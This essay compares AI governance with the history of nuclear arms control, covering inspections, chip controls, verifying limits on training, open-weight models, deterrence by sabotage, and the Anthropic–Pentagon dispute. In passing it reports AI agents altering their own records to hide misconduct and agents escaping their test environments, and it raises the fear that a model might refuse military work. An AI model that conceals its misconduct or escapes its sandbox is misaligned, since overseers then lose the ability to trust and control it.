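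Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state's survival. Historians think he was determined to have his own bomb anyway. Many American officials were equally unwilling to give theirs up, because they expected their monopoly to last and wanted the bomb to defend Europe. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that rivals will not see a plan for AI as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

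### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The treaty that governments eventually agreed on, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, was less ambitious. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being, and every other member promised never to get any. In return, the others gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

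The treaty relies on the method that Oppenheimer's group had rejected, as Y-12 remarks in a history of the 1946 plan. Countries run their own plants, and the IAEA's inspectors rely on material accounting, as American weapons sites do. For each plant they calculate

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Because of measurement errors, the amount of plutonium that inspectors measure never exactly matches a plant's records. Suppose a large plant extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%. Inspectors then can't distinguish ordinary error from a theft of 80 kg, ten times the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as enough for a bomb. This helps explain why *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against the diversion of plutonium. Inspectors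 reduce the problem by sealing containers, installing cameras and arriving at short notice.

They also have to find out in time. The agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). Its staff work out the routes by which a country could get bomb material and estimate how long each would take (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). The shortest routes, and those that involve the most sensitive material, get the most inspections.

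At first, inspectors concentrated on sites that countries had declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by secretly working on enrichment while inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 191 states had inspection agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the protocol. Countries that already have the bomb face much looser rules. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily at selected sites, and that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them only for particular items.

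In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. American allies such as Germany and Japan had less need for one, and many other countries never wanted one.

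Countries got round the controls in different ways. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty, but in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given governments warning, but none was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the programme.

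Inspections can miss an undeclared nuclear programme for years. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run one until the early 2000s, and could not determine whether some of the material was still unaccounted for. The treaty's members disagree about what to do. Their 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each failed over a single regional issue, according to Goodman (2026), *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*.

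### Are advanced chips the new uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that computing power is the best target for control because, unlike data and ideas, it depends on physical objects. They also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

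Chips are, if anything, harder to make than enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan produce nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China can't buy those machines and so can't make advanced chips cheaply in large numbers. Large data centres are also easy to see. A leading AI chip from 2024 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes.

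A chip is much easier to smuggle than a centrifuge plant. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. With so much uncertainty, nobody can account for chips the way they account for uranium. Companies that can't import chips may also rent them in another country over the internet, which breaks no border control.

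The number of chips needed for a given result also keeps falling. If efficiency improves threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Those chips would use less than two megawatts, and the building would be easy to miss in satellite images. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model behind R1, took about two months on 2,048 chips. That excludes earlier experiments, so the whole project took far more computing, but a rival who knew the training method could skip many of those experiments.

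Chip controls therefore affect who gets a new ability first more than who gets it eventually. The most capable models will probably keep needing the largest data centres, because leading developers use their efficiency gains to build better models. For an ability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as guiding a beginner through making a virus, the controls delay its spread by some years at most. They also do nothing about the millions of advanced chips that companies have already bought. Most of those chips lack the security features that control proposals rely on, though they will wear out or become uneconomical to run.

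American chip controls also lack the bargain that made most countries accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since China never agreed to go without advanced chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would add one. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier models, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict chips for countries that stayed out. Critics reply that a club of rich countries would deepen global inequality, as many people say the nuclear treaty has.

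The United States has also been inconsistent about what it wants to deny China. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. But strict controls are risky too. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. He worries that the prospect of this gap could tempt China to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there and daring the Americans to object.

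### How to check a limit on training

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without permission, each would want to check that the other was keeping its word. Most of the verification methods that researchers have proposed measure chips and computing, as the next table shows.

| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | A large undeclared data centre | Small sites, and what the chips in a known site are doing |
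| A register of chips, with visits and sealed cameras | Chips missing from their declared site | Forbidden work on chips that are where they should be |
| Chips that report their location | Chips in the wrong country | Use by a foreign customer over the internet |
| Chips that connect only to approved partners | An unauthorised large cluster | Older chips without the feature |
| Training records that inspectors can replay | A run that differs from its description | Work on chips that nobody declared |
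| AI inspectors that read code on site | Forbidden projects at a declared site | Deception good enough to fool the AI |

To check its location, a chip would exchange signals with several landmarks at known positions. Signals can't travel faster than light, so each delay gives a maximum distance to the chip. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. Chips could also need a new digital licence periodically and stop working without it. Because a determined owner might defeat these features, the three present them as a supplement to export controls.

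Replaying the training is the most ambitious of the methods. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, while the developer keeps a record of its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the fingerprints match. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of just 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method fails if the forbidden run is on chips missing from the inspectors' register.

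AI inspectors might ease the conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. A human inspector who reads a rival's code learns its secrets, but an AI model could read the code on site and report only whether the project complied. Both sides would first have to trust the model, which is harder because some AI agents have altered their own records to hide misconduct.

Inspectors could measure computing perfectly and still not know how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with a 1987 treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument does this for AI, and although researchers can examine a model's internal workings, their methods don't yet give results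 that experts on both sides of a treaty would accept.

Training is also getting harder to define. Much of the training of reasoning models consists of attempts to solve problems, and from outside, a computer doing that looks very much like one answering customers. A limit on the largest training runs might still be worthwhile, because those runs are the most likely to produce something new and the hardest to hide. It would work much less well as a lasting ban on a particular ability.

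### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without training their own. The French company Mistral did this in October 2026 with Large 4, which has a trillion weights (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Compressed to half a byte each, those weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Controls on training would not catch someone running the model on such a server.

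The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they are some months behind the best models that companies sell access to. Estimates of the gap vary with the ability being compared. The 90-day gap mentioned in the Reuters story about cryptography was for Chinese models in general. Ferguson reports that in April Anthropic expected others, including makers of open models, to match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. The gap is wider if one counts the stronger models that American companies keep to themselves.

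American companies release open models too. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% but cost ten times as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

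Low cost is also why many American companies use Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on the practice, whose examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

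That might protect American companies from hidden flaws and from dependence on a rival, but it would not limit spread. Someone who wants to make a virus can use an American open model just as well as a Chinese one. If the House chairs get what they want, there will be more capable open models.

People who favour wide access to AI models think it would make everyone safer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 of the world's largest organisations so they could repair their software, but not to small hospitals or town waterworks. With an open model, these smaller organisations could check their own systems without sending private data to anyone. Independent researchers can also study open models in ways that a company would not allow with a closed one, and no single company or government can cut off access to them.

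Like the case for resilience, this argument is strongest for software. But Ferguson quotes the analyst Naveen Krishnan's objection that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. Organisations that are slow to install fixes would also be exposed for months. Wide access helps much less against a pandemic, because people would still have to test and manufacture a vaccine even if an open model helped a thousand laboratories to design it.

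Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose a narrow international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Most open models could stay open, but governments would have to agree on a test, and China's developers would have to accept the result. Developers might also be able to publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The resulting models were hard to retrain on that subject and did about as well on others as models trained on the full data. However, they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, and it is unclear whether the method would work on a model capable enough to infer what was left out of its training data.

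### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Chip controls might keep dangerous AI from terrorists for a while, but they are unlikely to stop a great power. For great powers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence. They expect that a country close to overwhelming superiority in AI would frighten its rivals, who could end up dominated by that country or, if it lost control, by the AI itself. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and if every government expects this, none will try to gain such superiority. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker would be destroyed in return.

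They describe a series of escalating responses. A government would first spy on a rival's AI project, then covertly sabotage the training, for instance by bribing an insider or corrupting the data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other things its rival values.

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | AI malfunction |
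|---|---|---|
| The forbidden act | A nuclear attack | An attempt at dominance that has not yet harmed anyone |
| Noticing it | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Spies judge how far a project has got |
| The response | Destroying the attacker's country | Disabling the project |
| Its timing | Once the attack is under way | Before the project succeeds |
| Why the attacker can't escape it | Some weapons survive any first strike | Data centres are exposed and hard to protect |
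| If deterrence fails | Both countries lose | One country may dominate, or nobody controls the AI |

Sabotage is a more believable threat than nuclear retaliation, because a government could carry it out without inviting its own destruction. But it is also less frightening. If losing the money is the only penalty, a $100 billion project with a 20% chance of escaping sabotage is worth trying for any prize above $500 billion, and leaders who believe in superintelligence think the prize is far bigger. Hardly any prize would justify an 80% chance of the country being destroyed in a nuclear attack.

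The closest precedents for sabotaging AI projects are attacks on nuclear programmes, which have had mixed results. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them within months. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the monthly check on its highly enriched uranium was soon overdue. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs with some further work. The attacks damaged the plants, but inspectors could no longer verify where the material was.

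Sabotaging an AI project would damage the machines without destroying what the developer had learned. A developer with copies of its model's weights elsewhere could resume on other computers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that a rival could attack again, and that the largest data centres are hard to replace or hide. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

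Rivals would also have to know when to act, and a training run that could lead to dominance may look like any other, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If AI research sped up tenfold, a project would do what used to take ten months while a government spent one month deciding. The three think spying will provide enough warning, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would let rivals spy on most AI companies.

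If they are right, it is because those companies have poor security. A developer that reached SL5 would be much harder to spy on and sabotage, so protecting weights from theft would also weaken this form of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this, and they advise companies to defend themselves against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against the most capable states. That advice makes more sense to someone who worries most about a country racing ahead in secret than to someone who worries most about a hostile government stealing a model.

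Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count as an advantage of covert sabotage because the damage can pass for an accident. But a developer that blames bad luck doesn't learn that its rival is willing to attack. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, so a government would eventually have to reveal what it can do, and its rival could then fix the weakness.

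An open attack could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that countries have a reason to start a preventive war if they believe AI will give an enemy complete superiority, especially if the enemy can't credibly promise not to use it. To reduce that danger, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities and use cyberattacks wherever possible. Nuclear powers took similar steps during the Cold War, but only after they had learned from several crises how easily they could misread each other. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of hitting back, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Two AI powers might therefore never feel safe enough to stop building more.

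The best argument for the idea is that fear of sabotage could make governments willing to accept inspections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the stand-off to last for decades. They hope a country that wants to build a powerful system without having it attacked will let its rivals inspect its work, and that the rivals might eventually share a switch that can turn the system off. This would resemble the route to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers supported once each felt vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the great powers have reached that point with AI, according to Hatz. Ferguson notes that in March 2026 the White House described America's national strategy as "to achieve global AI dominance", which is the ambition that the threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage.

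## Who may build, own and command it

Treaties and export controls mostly affect which countries have a dangerous technology. Each country also has to settle who owns it and who decides how to use it. In every country with nuclear weapons, the state does both. Most frontier AI belongs to private companies, and in 2026 one of them went to court with the US government after refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models.

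### The state monopoly on the atom

Private firms did much of the work of the Manhattan Project. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, but the government owned it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also made bomb designs secret, made this wartime arrangement permanent. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to own all the fissile material in the country and nearly every plant that could make it. Companies went on running the plants as contractors. The act also banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons.

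Congress also wanted to keep the bomb from the military. Five civilians ran the commission, which could give the armed forces a bomb only on the president's order. Truman refused a military request for custody in 1948. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he let the Air Force have nine nuclear cores, and the military received most of the stockpile over the next decade or so.

State ownership suited bombs better than power stations. By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain were building reactors to make electricity, and American companies wanted to do the same. A new Atomic Energy Act that year let them build and own reactors with a federal licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Insurers would not cover a serious accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for victims. Nuclear weapons remained a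 government monopoly, and anyone who possesses one without authority now faces at least 25 years in prison.

Congress could open up nuclear power without opening up nuclear weapons because power stations and bombs are different things, even if both need uranium. AI would be much harder to divide that way. The US military has used a special version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has most of the same abilities as the version Anthropic sells to everybody else.

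### One person can give the order

In the United States the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. An aide follows the president with a briefcase known as the football, and the president carries a card, the biscuit, with codes that prove who is giving the order. Neither Congress nor the defense secretary has to agree. Missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch, but no such rule applies to the president.

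In the 1940s the main worry was that a general would use the bomb without permission, and giving the decision to an elected civilian addressed that. Later, Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, which left no time for a debate. Even so, presidents sometimes delegated the decision. Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

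In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the US president's power to launch nuclear weapons with the power of the people who run AI companies. Sam Altman or Dario Amodei can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons notes that this harm would come later, when other people misuse the model, whereas a launch order kills directly. But she thinks the comparison is a useful warning about leaving so much to one person. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polls she cites, and members of Congress have proposed requiring someone else's agreement before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. Some other nuclear powers already involve more than one person in the decision.

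The case for requiring a second person's approval is stronger for releasing an AI model than for launching nuclear weapons, because nobody has to decide on a release within half an hour. A company can spend weeks testing the model and consulting outsiders. Voters also can't remove the head of a company, who answers to a board and shareholders.

### Anthropic's two limits

In January 2026 Amodei criticised the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he told Bloomberg. Within weeks, others applied the comparison to his own company.

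American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

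The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the negotiations broke down. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to drop the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

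On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Enforced literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies whose computers it depends on. OpenAI announced the same evening that it had agreed to supply models for classified work. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, covered only national security systems. The next morning, the official whose memo had justified the designation emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

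The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She found that Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and can't change or shut down a model it has already delivered. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

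On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

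The two rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. A company that can't alter a delivered model could still train the next one to behave differently, and the military's tests might miss it. But every developer poses that risk, including OpenAI. Anthropic differed in having stated its limits openly, which if anything makes secret sabotage less likely.

Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect after the Washington decision, but the second law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the Washington decision threatens every defence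 contractor, Vincent reported that month. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

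### Thompson's prediction

Days after the break, the technology analyst Ben Thompson took Amodei's comparison literally in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argued that nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes as powerful, he reasoned, a company that controls it will have a power base that could rival the American military, and no government will tolerate that. He concluded that either Anthropic would leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He accepted that present models are nowhere near that powerful.

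The economist Noah Smith reached the same conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, though he counts Amodei as a friend and dislikes Hegseth's methods. He argues from the state's monopoly on force. If a private army can defeat a government, that government can no longer make laws or protect anyone. That is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Many people in the industry expect AI to be at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb. Smith says that if one company controlled a superintelligent system, its head would in effect rule the world, and if several companies did, their heads would be warlords.

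Federal law lets Americans own a tank with a working gun if they register the gun and pay a tax, although Smith also says they can't. The mistake is small, but the law shows that a state can protect its monopoly on force without taking every powerful weapon for itself.

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) makes the same point with a story in which a private company has built the atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers President Truman a version that disarms itself over cities, and keeps unrestricted bombs for itself. Torenberg, whose firm invests in AI companies, admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do. But he thinks people who object to the government using AI for military purposes have to explain why anyone else should have that power. Anthropic's case differs from the story in one respect, because its two limits were promises in a contract and it had no switch to enforce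 them. The story does fit developers that keep their strongest models for internal use, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Thompson mainly predicts what governments will do, which doesn't settle whether they should do it. If robbers attack people who cross a certain park at night, that is a good reason to take another route, but it doesn't excuse the robbers. Similarly, Thompson may have given Anthropic a good reason to back down without giving anyone else a reason to approve of the government's threats. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, thinks Thompson slips from saying what governments will do to saying they should do it, particularly when he writes that might makes right.

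Even as a prediction, Thompson's argument doesn't explain this dispute very well. Wiblin points out that a government afraid of private superweapons would have acted against the whole industry. This government punished only Anthropic and signed a contract with its main rival. Officials also kept working with Anthropic. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Claude Mythos by April. Thompson was writing about much stronger AI, so none of this refutes his prediction, but it doesn't confirm it either.

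A state may tolerate a private power for a long time before taking it over, as Britain did with the East India Company. In the early nineteenth century the company had an army of around 200,000 men and governed much of India. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company from 1773, but the Crown did not take over the company's territory until 1858, after a great rebellion. Thompson's two outcomes leave out this sort of gradual regulation, although he himself recommends new laws for surveillance.

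### What governments should do instead

Thompson quotes the best argument for letting the government decide, which comes from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Someone has to judge what counts as an autonomous weapon, or as defence, and Luckey thinks elected leaders should do so rather than company executives. The Pentagon had a related complaint about Anthropic. An official testified that the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits, which no general would want to do during a battle.

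Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to end the contract and find another supplier, but denies that democracy requires more than that. He argues that people in a democracy can refuse to work on projects they object to without the state crushing them. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to want AI companies to be able to restrict military use as to want the military to decide alone. The poll doesn't settle who should decide, since a majority can favour limits and still want Congress to write them. But Congress hasn't written any, so for now the choice is between a company's limits and whatever the executive branch considers lawful.

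The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, a general change in how people make things, than like a single weapon. Factories made tanks and poison gas possible, but governments did not respond by taking over every factory. They banned or licensed particular products and punished particular acts. Patel would regulate harmful uses of AI in the same way.

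Patel's comparison fits most uses of AI far better than the nuclear one does. It works less well for harms that are over before anyone can respond. Turning a car factory into an arms industry takes years, and neighbouring countries can watch it happen, whereas a user can go from a harmless question to a dangerous one in seconds. If people lose control of an AI, there might also be no human culprit to punish. His approach therefore needs some checks on the models themselves, at least for the few abilities that could kill millions of people in a single use.

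In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms such as buying shares in them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking stakes. Thierer argues that officials would then choose which firms and technical methods succeed, and that competition does this better. He would rely on broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

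Nuclear history partly supports him. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a similar conflict, since a safety rule that delayed a profitable model would also cost the Treasury money. But the government monopoly of the 1940s produced the hydrogen bomb and the first nuclear submarine within about a decade, so state ownership doesn't necessarily stop innovation.

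On the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Many readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. He explained in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take their companies.

The US government probably couldn't nationalise AI companies under the Defense Production Act, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes property for public use. In 1952, the Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A new law could authorise nationalisation with compensation, but the government would get only the model weights and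 computers, and couldn't make the researchers stay. Ackerman also objects to AI embedding itself in what he calls the Security State. Public ownership would put AI directly under the control of the government that runs the security agencies, unless Congress placed it elsewhere.

### Licensing a reactor and licensing a model

Licensing is a compromise between state ownership and a free market. To build a nuclear power station in the United States, a company must first convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the design and site are safe. The commission refuses a licence if the evidence is inadequate. Once the plant is running, the commission keeps inspectors there full-time and can order a shutdown. Getting a licence takes a long time. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 and got its licence in February 2012.

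No AI law in force works like that. The US government has tested some frontier models before release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, but under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024.

American states have gone further, mostly by requiring disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that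 will be the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

The European Union has the strongest powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, over the agents that escaped their test environments. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would give the Commission little control over the strongest models, which the companies keep for internal use.

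In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed something closer to nuclear licensing. Developers of frontier models would have to assess the risks, let outsiders test the models and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

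| Regime | Main duties | Can the government stop a project in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power licence | Prove safety before building, accept resident inspectors | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| US federal AI testing | Give testers access, by agreement | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Publish safety plans and report incidents; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | No |
| European Union | Cooperate with evaluations | It can restrict sales, but developers need no licence first |
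| Amodei's November plan | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators on site, a waiting period | Yes, for risky training |

The plan includes inspectors and the power to refuse a model, but it would have to work much faster than nuclear regulation. A model would be long out of date after a review as long as Vogtle's. Reactor safety officials also have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. An AI regulator would have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model misbehaves, so it might have to refuse nearly everything or approve models on weak evidence. Even a 90-day delay could erase the lead over Chinese developers if they really are only 90 days behind and don't wait too, at least if the lead depends on using each model to build the next.

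David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. There are grounds for suspicion in a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico had published a month earlier. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Ackerman was appalled that the threshold for intervention was more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise.

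The capture argument fits that draft better than the November plan. A weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones would save large developers money. A power to block training runs would first restrict the companies with the largest runs, including Anthropic. That power could still protect them from competition later, if a newcomer with a cheaper method had to satisfy a regulator whose tests the incumbents had helped design. Exempting small developers, as New York does, reduces that problem but leaves a small company with a very capable model outside the rules. Congress could reduce the incumbents' influence by having an independent body write the tests and by paying for enough government experts to check them.

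### Who controls the controllers?

A monopoly on nuclear weapons gives a government little power over its own citizens. AI could help it read their messages, break up protests and find out who is talking to journalists, none of which it can do with a hydrogen bomb. Amodei's statement in February gave the example of movement and web-browsing records, which American agencies can legally buy without a warrant. No agency has enough staff to read them all, but an AI model could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Rulers have also always depended on soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders that autonomous weapons would carry out.

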